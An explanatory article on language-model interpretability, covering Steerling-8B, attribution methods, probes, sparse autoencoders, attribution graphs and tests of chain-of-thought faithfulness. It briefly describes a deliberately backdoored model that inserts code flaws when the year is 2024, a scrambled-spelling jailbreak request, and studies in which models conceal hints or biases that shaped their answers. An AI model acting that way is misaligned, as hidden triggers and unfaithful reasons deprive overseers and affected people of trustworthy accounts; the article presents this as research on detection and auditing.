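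Computing costs are a bigger obstacle. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. If the ordinary model cost $10,000 to train, the sparse one would cost between $1 million and $10 million. Part of the reason is that AI chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros prevent them from working this way. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion calculations a second on full blocks, but only about 60 trillion on everything else.

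Better software could make sparse models more efficient, but Gao and colleagues think they can never match the efficiency of ordinary models and are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A hospital therefore cannot expect to buy a sparse version of a leading language model.

The team suggests using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar test with colons had a weaker effect. If the method works for larger models, researchers could use it to examine one narrow behaviour, such as refusing requests,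 without rebuilding the whole model.

### Passing the output through named concepts

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that sparse training limits how a model computes but does not determine what its parts mean. People have to work out the meanings afterwards. A concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2020, instead starts with a fixed list of named concepts, such as "fever" and "low oxygen". The network estimates how strongly each concept applies, then calculates its answer from those estimates alone. A doctor can see which concepts led to the answer, correct an estimate, and see how the answer changes.

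No list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to choose the next word. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) therefore gave Steerling-8B 33,732 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed concepts that it learns itself, and a remainder for whatever neither group captures.

Software built the list of concepts. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, a program grouped similar tags, and a language model named each group. Further steps merged near-duplicates. The concepts range from branches of mathematics to tones of voice, and include 38 labels for references to demographic groups. A smaller model then labelled all the training text, about 11 billion passages, so that Steerling-8B could learn to recognise the concepts while it learned to write.

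Unlike the models described so far, Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in blanks. It starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the one it predicts with the most confidence. Guide Labs chose this design partly because the model is trained on text with many words blanked out, so blanking out a word is a fair way to test how much that word mattered. As in the earlier models, the last step is to give every token in the vocabulary a score.

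### Taking one score apart

The score z of a token in Steerling-8B is an exact sum:

z = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · w) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · w) + ε · w

The first sum covers the named concepts. The activation kᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the model detects concept i. Kᵢ is the concept's vector and w is the token's vector, and multiplying them gives the concept's effect on that token's score. The second sum does the same for the unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. Later in training, Guide Labs limited each sum to the strongest concepts at each position, 32 named and 128 unnamed.

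Take the earlier example, in which a model completes "After reviewing the file, the bank decided to" and gives "refuse" a score of 3 and "approve" a score of 2. Suppose the concept "consumer debt" has an activation of 0.9 and an effect of 1.5 on "refuse". It then contributes 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 to that score. With invented numbers for the other parts, the two scores might break down like this:

| Part of the score | "refuse" | "approve" | Difference |
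|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer debt | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Formal correspondence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Home ownership | −0.45 | 0.60 | −1.05 |
| **All named concepts** | **1.20** | **1.50** | **−0.30** |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.40 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Remainder | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **3.00** | **2.00** | **1.00** |

The bank might tell the applicant that consumer debt led to the refusal, since it contributed more to "refuse" than any other named concept. But if the bank removed consumer debt from both scores, "refuse" would still lead by 0.25. Together, the named concepts favour approval, and the unnamed ones turn the result into a refusal. An exact breakdown can still produce a misleading reason if the bank reports only the named parts. The bank can at least see this in the table, which it could not do with an ordinary model.

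Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a score passes through concepts by dividing the size of the named and unnamed totals by the size of all three parts. For "refuse" this gives

(1.20 + 1.40) / (1.20 + 1.40 + 0.40) ≈ 0.87

Steerling-8B's average was 0.876 before it was trained to follow instructions. This figure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it doesn't mean that people can understand 88% of a prediction. In the example, named concepts make up only 40% of the total.

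Guide Labs could have raised the figure to 100% by removing the remainder altogether. It tried this in a smaller model and decided against it because the model lost too much ability. So even in a model designed to show that readability requires little loss of performance, the developers preserved performance by keeping a part that nobody can read.

### How far to trust the names

The breakdown covers only the final step. The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the rest is mostly an ordinary opaque network. The table shows that consumer debt had an activation of 0.9, but not which calculations turned the applicant's letter into that number. Madsen and colleagues promise answers to particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to an output, but do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

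A concept can also carry information that its name leaves out, which researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. In a loan model, "home ownership" might similarly carry information about ethnicity. An auditor who found that the demographic concepts contributed nothing could then wrongly conclude that ethnicity played no part. During training, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept estimates with the supplied labels, which makes leakage less likely but does not rule it out.

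The company checked the names with people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only a list of words typical of the passages labelled with it. They judged that the list showed a recognisable concept 55% of the time, showed a borderline one 27% of the time, and was incoherent or noisy 17% of the time. In a second round, people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people scored 3.50, and names of related but different concepts scored 2.72 or lower.

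The names are therefore good descriptions of the word lists. But the study examined the labelled text, not the vectors inside Steerling-8B. To check the vectors, Guide Labs had a language model rate how well each concept's name matched the tokens its vector raised most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, which suggests that the names are usually relevant but doesn't justify relying on any one of them when refusing somebody a loan.

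Machine-made labels can be unreliable. Barbiero and colleagues tested three models that handle both images and text, of the kind researchers use to label concepts automatically. They showed the models pictures of a digit in increasingly strong shades of red and checked whether the models ranked them correctly. All three made many mistakes, and two could change their answer when the same pictures appeared in reverse order. They then repaired one model's ranking without retraining it, by comparing each new picture with a series of examples already in the right order. Guide Labs' labels are for text, so this is only indirect evidence against them, but it is a good reason to check by hand the concepts that matter most to a decision.

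Another way to test a concept is to change it and see whether the output changes as its name implies. Steerling-8B allows this without retraining, by adding a concept's vector to its activations or subtracting it. At first, changing about a third of the less common concepts had no effect. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to such changes. After that, it expressed the chosen concept more strongly than an earlier version that had the concept described in its prompt (1.25 out of 2, against 0.91), but the quality of its text was lower (1.06, against 1.59).

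Barbiero and colleagues built small models to compare designs. In one that resembled Steerling, suppressing a group of concepts nearly eliminated the words associated with that group. A bank could use this method to check whether marital status affects its decisions, by suppressing the concept, running the same applications again, and counting how many results change. The test would miss any information about marital status that had leaked into other concepts.

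### What Steerling-8B gives up

Guide Labs reports that its concept layer lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as models get larger. To measure this, Madsen and colleagues trained families of small models with and without the layer, with the largest training runs using about 1,000 times as much computing as the smallest. Some models predicted the next token and others filled in blanks. In both types, the models with the layer improved slightly faster as computing increased. Ten times as much computing cut the loss of next-token models by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For models that filled in blanks, it cut the loss by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it.

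There is no sign in these figures that the cost grows with scale, at least over the range tested. But they exaggerate how well the concept models scale, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. All the models used the same list of concepts, so the layer took up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest ones. This put the smallest models at a disadvantage that shrinks as models get larger. The team's preferred formula, fitted to the small models, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close but slightly worse than predicted.

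Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size from other developers, which had each used about 2 to 16 times as much computing. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while the other six averaged 57.8%. Its average was about 11% lower in relative terms, close to the "within approximately 10%" that the company reports. Steerling-8B beat two of the older models, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, and trailed the best, OLMo 2 7B, by almost 16 percentage points. The most direct test of the concept layer's effect on performance would instead be to train a second 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without that layer.

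This gap doesn't show how much performance the model loses by being readable, because some of it probably comes from using less computing power and some comes from training mistakes unrelated to concepts. Guide Labs blanked out too much of the text late in the first stage and used too little mathematics and code, though a later stage fixed much of these problems. The comparison shows that a readable model can compete with some opaque models of its size, but not how well the same model would have done without its concept layer.

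The version that follows instructions, which is the one most organisations would want, compares less well:

| Average benchmark score | Steerling-8B | Average of the other models | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base version, seven tests | 51.6% | 57.8% | 67.3% |
| Instruction version, six tests | 33.6% | 45.4% | 55.4% |

The instruction-tuned version scored 29.5% on GPQA, a hard multiple-choice science test on which guessing would earn about 25%, and 10.4% on a mathematics benchmark. It trails models that are themselves far behind the leading ones, some of which have trillions of parameters. Guide Labs claims that the loss in performance from making a model readable stays small at that scale, but this is a projection from much smaller models.

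The company also has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells this approach. It has still published its unfavourable results, including the failed first attempt at steering and the weak scores of the instruction version. Barbiero and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and several universities, tested the model separately and found that when they set aside the unnamed concepts, its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of the named ones. This count is higher than the limit of 32 in the final sum because it instead measures how the model's internal state responds to small changes in the input. Cutting the number to 16, which a person could read through, made the model perform worse.

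### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues make the boldest claim against the trade-off. Their Standard Interpretable Model is a theory of how to build models that people can understand. It requires a model to use each concept as its user does, to base its output only on those concepts, and to combine them simply enough for the user to follow. They write that the theory's "most important finding" is that a model can meet these requirements and still be as powerful as an opaque one, which would mean that the trade-off comes from how models are designed and can be avoided.

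This seems to conflict with their own mathematics. If Z is the input, C the concepts calculated from it, Ŷ the prediction made from those concepts and Y the correct answer, then

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I(Y; X) is the amount of information that X contains about Y. Concepts cannot contain more information about the answer than the text they came from, and they usually contain less. A diagnosis based only on "fever" and "low oxygen" ignores everything else in the patient's notes.

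Their solution is to add a second, unrestricted part, called a residual, that supplies the missing information. (The remainder in Steerling-8B has a similar role.) The two parts must meet two conditions:

- **Isolation:** the readable part learns as if the residual did not exist. The residual then learns to correct its errors. Anyone who switches the residual off gets back exactly the readable model that would have resulted from training it alone.
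- **Consistency:** changing a concept changes the full model's score by the same amount as it changes the readable part's score.

If the concepts and the residual are trained together, the residual may learn the easy part of the task and leave the concepts with little influence on the output. Isolation prevents this. In one small model with an unrestricted residual, changing the concepts had only about a third as much effect as in a model with no residual. The new design kept most of the effect. Of the four models tested, the Steerling-like one showed the weakest effect, although the team had to change its concepts by a different method.

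The team trained these models on simple children's stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They measured performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The model that used only concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the new design did best among the readable models. When the team switched off the residual in the new design, its perplexity rose to about the level of the concept-only model.

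So the trade-off now exists within a single model. The readable part is still far less capable than an opaque model, and most of the improvement comes from a part that nobody can read. Barbiero and colleagues show that one model can contain both parts and that people can separate them cleanly, but not that the readable part can account for the full model's performance. They also write in their summary that the new models "match" opaque ones, but in the experiment they only came close.

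The design could still help the bank by showing when a refusal has no readable reason, which an ordinary language model does not do. With isolation, the bank could run each application with and without the residual. If both runs lead to a refusal, the concepts alone are enough to explain it. If only the full model refuses, the bank knows it has no readable reason and can send the case to a loan officer.

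Consistency is of limited help to the applicant because it only guarantees what happens when someone changes the "consumer debt" concept and leaves her file alone. If she pays off a loan, the text of her file changes too, and the residual may also change. The bank would have to run the new file through the full model before promising her a different result.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of designs published up to late 2025, is more cautious. It agrees that readability and performance can go together, but describes an "alignment tax", meaning that a model may lose ability or need extra labelled data when its internal parts have to match human concepts. It leaves open when such constraints help a model and when they hold it back, and notes that most of the designs had been tested only at small or moderate scale.

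The Backpack language model shows how a readable design can reduce performance. It gives each word several fixed vectors, one for each sense, and predicts text from a weighted sum of them. A person can inspect a sense of "bank" or change it without retraining the model. But adding up fixed senses may not capture phrases whose meaning depends on how the words interact. The Kolmogorov–Arnold network, another readable design, replaces ordinary weights with curves that people can plot, but it often performs worse than a standard network as it gets larger.

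Steerling-8B is newer and larger than most of the models the survey covers, so it weakens the objection about scale, but it does not remove the gap. The disagreement is partly about what should count as a readable model. The loss in performance may be small if people only need to see exactly how much of each output they can explain. But no language model has yet met the stricter standard, that people can explain nearly all of each output, without a large loss in performance.

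### When a weaker but readable model is worth using

A bank has little reason to choose Steerling-8B over an additive model or a short rule list for the loan decision. Both can be about as accurate as opaque models on tabular data, and neither has unnamed concepts. A readable language model would be more useful for the letters that come with an application. The bank could check which concepts the model detected in a letter before any of that information reached the lending rule.

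A hospital should be reluctant to use Steerling-8B to suggest diagnoses. A doctor could see that "blood clots" contributed to a suggestion, but if the model missed a clot that a stronger model might have identified, the doctor could not tell from the concept list, because a concept the model fails to detect just has a low activation. The hospital could run the paired test from the loan example on its own cases, comparing Steerling-8B with the best opaque model it can obtain. If the opaque model identifies 30 more serious conditions per 1,000 patients, the named concepts would have to prevent at least as much harm as missing those conditions would cause.

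The helpline might use Steerling-8B's concepts to screen incoming messages while a counsellor or a stronger model writes the replies. Staff could choose the concepts related to self-harm, check them by hand against past messages, and send any message that strongly activates one to a counsellor. A reviewer could then see which concept caused the message to be flagged. The model's weak benchmark scores matter less here because screening is a narrower job than holding a conversation. The helpline would still need to count the dangerous messages the model misses, such as one from someone who has given away a cat and paid all the bills.

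## Explaining a finished model from its inputs and its insides

An organisation that finds readable language models too weak can keep a stronger opaque one and try to explain its outputs afterwards. This does not reduce performance, because the original model still produces the output, but the explanation may be incomplete or wrong. Some methods change the input and record the effect on the output. Others examine the model's activations and may rewrite them in a more readable form. Researchers can then run the model with the readable version in place of the original activations to measure how much that version leaves out.

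### Scoring the sentences of a loan letter

Input attribution gives each part of an input a score for its influence on the output. It applies the idea behind Breiman's scrambling test to a single case. Two of the best-known methods, LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), run the model on altered copies of the input.

Suppose an applicant's letter contains the sentences "I missed a payment in March" and "I was in hospital that month". The bank removes one or both, leaves the rest of the letter alone, and gets these results (the numbers are invented):

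| Sentences in the letter | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Both | 60% |
| Missed payment only | 70% |
| Hospital only | 30% |
| Neither | 20% |

SHAP adds the sentences one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes:

missed payment: ½ [(70 − 20) + (60 − 30)] = 40 points

hospital: ½ [(30 − 20) + (60 − 70)] = 0 points

The scores always add up to the difference in the result between the full letter and the letter with neither sentence, which is 40 points here. But the hospital sentence scores zero even though it affects the result, because it has two opposite effects that cancel out. It makes refusal more likely on its own, perhaps because illness threatens her income, but less likely next to the missed payment, perhaps because it excuses the lapse.

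LIME fits a linear formula to the same results and gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the real letter. With a weight of 1 for the full letter, ½ for each copy with one sentence missing and ¼ for the copy with neither, the formula is

probability of refusal ≈ 28.9 + 36.7 × (missed payment) − 3.3 × (hospital)

where each bracket is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it is not. The hospital sentence now lowers the probability of refusal by 3.3 points. Comparing the real letter with a copy that lacks only that sentence gives a third answer, 10 points.

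All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A bank that relied on SHAP could tell the applicant that her hospital stay made no difference, even though it helped her. In their review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. They consider these methods useful for debugging and a first audit, but the scores show only which words mattered, not what the model did with them.

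The bank can avoid much of the ambiguity by reporting the comparisons. For example, it could say that removing the sentence about the missed payment lowered the probability of refusal from 60% to 30%. This is a fact about the model that anyone with the same access can check. The bank can't report every comparison for a long letter, because 30 sentences give more than a billion combinations, so SHAP programs use a sample of them.

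LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's parameters, or weights. If a commercial service returns only text, the bank can run each version repeatedly and count the refusals, though this can take many runs. With 100 runs of each version, the 95% range around a 10-point difference extends about 13 points either way, so it includes zero. With 400 runs of each, it extends about 7 points, so it excludes zero.

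### Probes and the difference between present and used

A bank might worry that its model can detect from a letter that the applicant is pregnant, even if she never mentions it. The bank can test this with a probe, a small classifier that is often a logistic regression. It collects letters from applicants whose pregnancy status it knows, records the model's activations at one layer for each letter, and trains the probe to predict pregnancy from those activations. If the probe works on new letters, the information is present at that layer.

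A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information to produce its output. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be at another layer or in a form that the probe cannot detect. An elaborate probe may also compute the answer itself from incidental clues. Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations.

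To find out whether the information matters, the bank can remove it and let the model finish its computation. If h is the vector of activations and w is the direction the probe has learned, the altered vector is

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 1), h′ is (−0.5, 0.5). The dot product of w with any vector altered in this way is zero, so this probe can no longer tell letters apart. If some refusals turn into approvals, the removed information probably contributed to those refusals, although the change may have damaged other information too. If no decisions change, the model may have used another copy of the same information elsewhere.

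Sometimes it is enough to know that information is present inside a model. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe from simple contrasts, such as answering yes or no to a question about doing something dangerous, and it detected the hidden behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. The behaviour had been planted and left an unusually clear trace, so this is weak evidence about problems that arise on their own.

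A helpline running its own model could use a probe in the same way, to flag messages from people in danger. It would need to count how many of these messages the probe misses, but not to know whether the model's replies depend on the information the probe detects.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

A probe can find only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders look for features without being told what they are. An autoencoder of this kind is a separate small network that researchers attach to a finished model, whose own parameters stay fixed, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. It approximates a vector of activations x as a sum of vectors from a large learned dictionary:

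x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the vector for one feature, and f is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all f values are zero for any given token. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active. An activation of thousands of numbers might then become a list that includes "late payment" and "formal apology".

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

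The first term measures what the approximation loses, and the second penalises long lists. A larger λ makes the list shorter and easier to read but less accurate, so the explanation has its own trade-off between performance and transparency. In early work on small models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that accuracy fell smoothly as the lists became shorter. No list length stood out as the natural one, which the paper presents as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide activations into features.

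The most informative test is to replace x with x̂ and run the rest of the model. If its predictions get worse, the list of features is missing something the model was using, even if the features' names look sensible. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reported this test for GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. With x̂ in place of x, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

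By another measure, the same autoencoder scored 98.2%. This measure compares the approximation with wiping out the activations altogether:

share recovered = (loss when wiped − loss with x̂) / (loss when wiped − original loss)

Suppose, using losses invented to match the published percentage, that the original loss is 2.0 and wiping the activations raises it to 10.0. An approximation with a loss of 2.144 then recovers 7.856 of the 8 points, or 98.2%. The score is high mainly because the comparison is with a model made useless by wiping its activations. The 10% figure matters more to a hospital, because a model can lose much of its rarely needed medical knowledge while its average loss rises only slightly.

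Newer autoencoders still lose information. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained them for three Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. In the smallest model, replacing x with x̂ did little harm in the first two layers, much more in the next few, and then gradually less in deeper ones. Raising the target from 80 active features to 160 generally improved the model's predictions but hardly changed how closely x̂ matched x. An approximation can therefore be numerically close to the original and still omit information that affects the output.

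He and colleagues also looked for features that were active while a model refused to explain how to hack into a computer. Strengthening selected features made the models more likely to refuse. This is better evidence than a feature's name, because it shows that the features affect what the model does. However, the researchers counted any reply containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so a reply that apologised and then helped would also have counted.

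Barez and colleagues catalogue other weaknesses of the lists. Training the same autoencoder again from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features. A general feature can also fail to fire because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. In one example, a feature for words starting with S did not fire on "short", which had its own feature. A "missed payment" feature might likewise fail to fire on a letter about a missed mortgage payment. As with Steerling-8B's named concepts, an inactive feature for ethnicity therefore doesn't rule out that ethnicity influenced the output. In recent tests, simple probes detected concepts that an auditor could name in advance more reliably than sparse autoencoders did.

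### Tracing an answer through features

A list of features does not explain how one leads to another. In March 2025, two papers from Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through features to the words of the prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It works roughly as follows:

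1. Train a network of readable features to imitate the model's MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what those layers will output from what they receive.
2. Put the imitation in place of the MLP layers. For the prompt under study, keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine where information moves, and add an error term wherever the imitation falls short.
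3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer. Each contribution is the feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection.
4. Remove the parts with little influence, and group related features by hand.
5. Suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In one of their examples, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, Haiku answered "visual disturbances". In the graph, features for pregnancy and blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. These activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, including disturbed vision.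 A weaker set of features represented gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of those other disorders. The preeclampsia features in the graph therefore did affect the answer, and a doctor could recognise the reasoning. But this was a textbook case. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain, and the features for one of the heart conditions behind that answer received only weak input from his symptoms. The team could not tell whether the model had weighed the two likely conditions against each other.

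### How much the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues had the rough impression that the graphs were satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on one model from 2024. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Running the imitation in place of the original model gives a more objective figure. Ameisen and colleagues did this without error terms for a small 18-layer model, and the imitation's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict. For Haiku they report a different measure, a reconstruction error of 21.7%, even with 30 million features.

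Adding the error terms makes the imitation match the original exactly on the prompt under study. The explanation is still incomplete, because the error terms supply whatever the features do not reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. They resemble the unreadable remainder in Steerling-8B. One prompt used scrambled spelling to disguise a request to write malicious software. The part of the graph covering the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the graph could not show why Haiku refused.

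The method also takes attention as given, so its graphs can omit the reason for a choice that depends on attention. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model knew 1945 was right. A bank that asks a model to choose between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse" could get an equally uninformative graph.

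The graphs also normally leave out inactive features. If a hospital's model fails to suggest a blood clot because other features suppressed the one for clots, the graph will not show that feature unless somebody thinks to add it. This makes the omission hard to trace, and a doctor is also unlikely to notice it.

Later work has made attribution graphs easier to produce and read. Anthropic (2025) released a free library that draws them for popular open-weights models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features with less human work. *ADAG* (2026) describes groups of neurons automatically. It uses the model's own neurons instead of training an imitation of the model, and it leaves the output for the given prompt unchanged. Its tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B include questions about capital cities, which are much simpler than a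 loan decision.

Larger problems remain. According to a review by Barez and colleagues, which covers methods up to mid-2026, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour under study, and most methods explain one token at a time. Explaining one token may be enough for a loan decision of "refuse" or "approve", but a list of diagnoses or a reply to a person in distress can run to hundreds of tokens. Training the imitation also takes a lot of computation, about 3,800 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 9 billion parameters.

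The reviewers' most important warning is that two networks can give the same outputs by different methods. An imitation might contain a feature that the original lacks, or lack one that it has. Failing to find a harmful mechanism in the imitation is therefore poor evidence that the original is safe. Suppressing features in the original model is important because it tests the explanation on the model that made the decision. Weight-sparse transformers avoid the problem because the readable network is the model itself.

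### Which methods a deployer can use

Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs all require access to a model's activations, and testing their results means changing those activations while the model runs. In practice, this requires having the weights. Barez and colleagues note that organisations that use a model as a black box often lack this access. A hospital that uses a commercial model through a text interface can change the patient's notes and compare the answers, but it cannot look for a preeclampsia feature the way Anthropic could in its own model, Haiku.

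The hospital could ask the provider for such an analysis but could not repeat it. It could also run an open-weights model on its own computers, though that model may perform worse than the best commercial one. It should not use an open model to explain a commercial one, because the two may reach the same answer, such as preeclampsia, in different ways.

### What to write in the file

Each method supports a different kind of statement in a bank's file on a refusal. The examples below assume the bank has run the relevant test on this applicant's letter.

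| Method | The file can state | The file should not state |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | "Without the sentence about the missed payment, the probability of refusal was 30% instead of 60%." | "The model considered her unreliable." |
| Probe | "A probe that is right for 90% of test letters detected pregnancy in the model's activations." | "Her pregnancy led to the refusal," or "Her pregnancy played no part." |
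| Sparse autoencoder | "A feature that we labelled 'late payment' was active, and suppressing it changed the answer to approval." | "No feature for ethnicity was active, so ethnicity played no part." |
| Attribution graph | "We traced one path from the missed payment to the refusal. Suppressing its features in the original model changed the answer." | "This is how the model reached its decision." |

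The file should also record the model version, the instructions the model received and every altered letter, including those that made no difference. Otherwise the bank could keep trying changes until one supported a reason it liked. If the bank used an autoencoder or a graph, it should also record how much the model's predictions worsened when the readable version replaced the original, measured on letters like this one.

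The first row is the most useful to the applicant, because she can dispute the missed payment or ask the bank to run the letter again with a correction. But the comparison doesn't prove that a missed payment is a good reason to refuse her, or that the model would treat another applicant's missed payment the same way.

A doctor can use the same method by deleting one entry at a time from a patient's notes. If the model still suggests the same diagnosis after each finding that should support it is deleted, the doctor has good reason to distrust the suggestion. This can miss the effect of a finding that the notes mention twice, so the doctor should delete all mentions of it together.

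The helpline's model produces a whole reply, so there is no single probability to compare. A reviewer would first have to choose something to count, such as whether the reply includes a question about immediate danger. The reviewer could then take the message from the person who gave away a cat and paid all the bills, remove the sentence about the cat, and run both versions a few hundred times. The file could include how often each version produced a question about danger, but those figures wouldn't show whether the rest of the reply was helpful.

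## Testing the reasons a model gives for itself

A hospital that uses a commercial model through a text interface can't inspect its activations, but it can ask the model for reasons. These written reasons are the only explanation most users get. They may sound plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer, but anyone with access to the text interface can test them. They can add a hint to the prompt and check whether the reasons mention it, or remove a fact cited in the reasons and check whether the answer changes. They can also reword and repeat the question to see how often the answer changes even when the facts stay the same.

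### Reasons before and after the answer

Suppose the bank's model reads an applicant's letter and writes, "Debt payments take 45% of her income, which is high for this loan. Refuse." The first sentence is a chain of thought, and it can affect the decision because it comes first. If the model writes "Refuse" before the sentence about debt, that sentence comes too late to affect the decision. It may still be accurate, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that a model generates such an explanation by the same process as the answer, with no separate record of how it reached that answer.

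*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes failures of both kinds. After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits from one column to the next, but an attribution graph showed that it had also used memorised patterns for adding nearby numbers. In the other case, a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, but it had worked backwards from the hint to get an intermediate value that fitted.

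*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unsound explanations, which cite factors that did not affect the answer, from incomplete ones, which omit factors that did. It illustrates incompleteness with an older experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (candidate A) and a 26-year-old woman (candidate B). Over 100 runs, the model preferred A 26% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two genders and changed nothing else, it preferred A 70% of the time. Most of the explanations mentioned skills or age, but none mentioned gender.

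The researchers found this bias only by changing a fact and running the model again. Nobody could have found it by reading one explanation closely, because the skills the explanation cited were all in the text.

### Planting a hint

The hint test uses multiple-choice questions and an influence that the tester controls:

1. Ask each question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as "I think the answer is C".
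3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the explanations for those answers mention the hint.

Some answers would have switched anyway, because a model's answers vary. Researchers therefore adjust the result:

disclosure = (explanations that mention the hint / answers that switched) / α

Here α, which is at most 1, adjusts for switches that happened by chance, and the result cannot exceed 100%. If 200 answers switch and 45 of the explanations mention the hint, the unadjusted figure is 22.5%. With an α of 0.9, the adjusted figure is 25%.

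In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another study from the same year, which Barez and colleagues also cite, found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in reasoning. Because the two figures for R1 differ so much, reports of a disclosure rate should always describe the hints and questions used to measure it.

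These models are no longer current, but small models from 2026 do no better. Luo and colleagues measured disclosure rates of 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma-4-12B. When they told the models to ignore any opinion in the prompt, disclosure among the answers that the hint still changed fell to about 2% for Qwen and zero for Gemma. A bank that tells its model to disregard a loan officer's opinion may therefore find it harder to notice when the opinion affects a decision.

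The main objection to hint tests, made by Zaman and Srivastava (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, is that an explanation can fail them because it is incomplete rather than unfaithful. A short text must omit most of what a large network computes. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. When Zaman and Srivastava let the models use more computation to answer, disclosure of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

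They also found that a hint can affect a model's answer through its chain of thought, even when the chain of thought never mentions the hint. For example, suppose a loan officer's note says "I'd refuse this one". The model then writes at length about the applicant's debts, says little about her steady job, and refuses the loan. The note influenced which facts the model wrote about, and those written facts led to the refusal.

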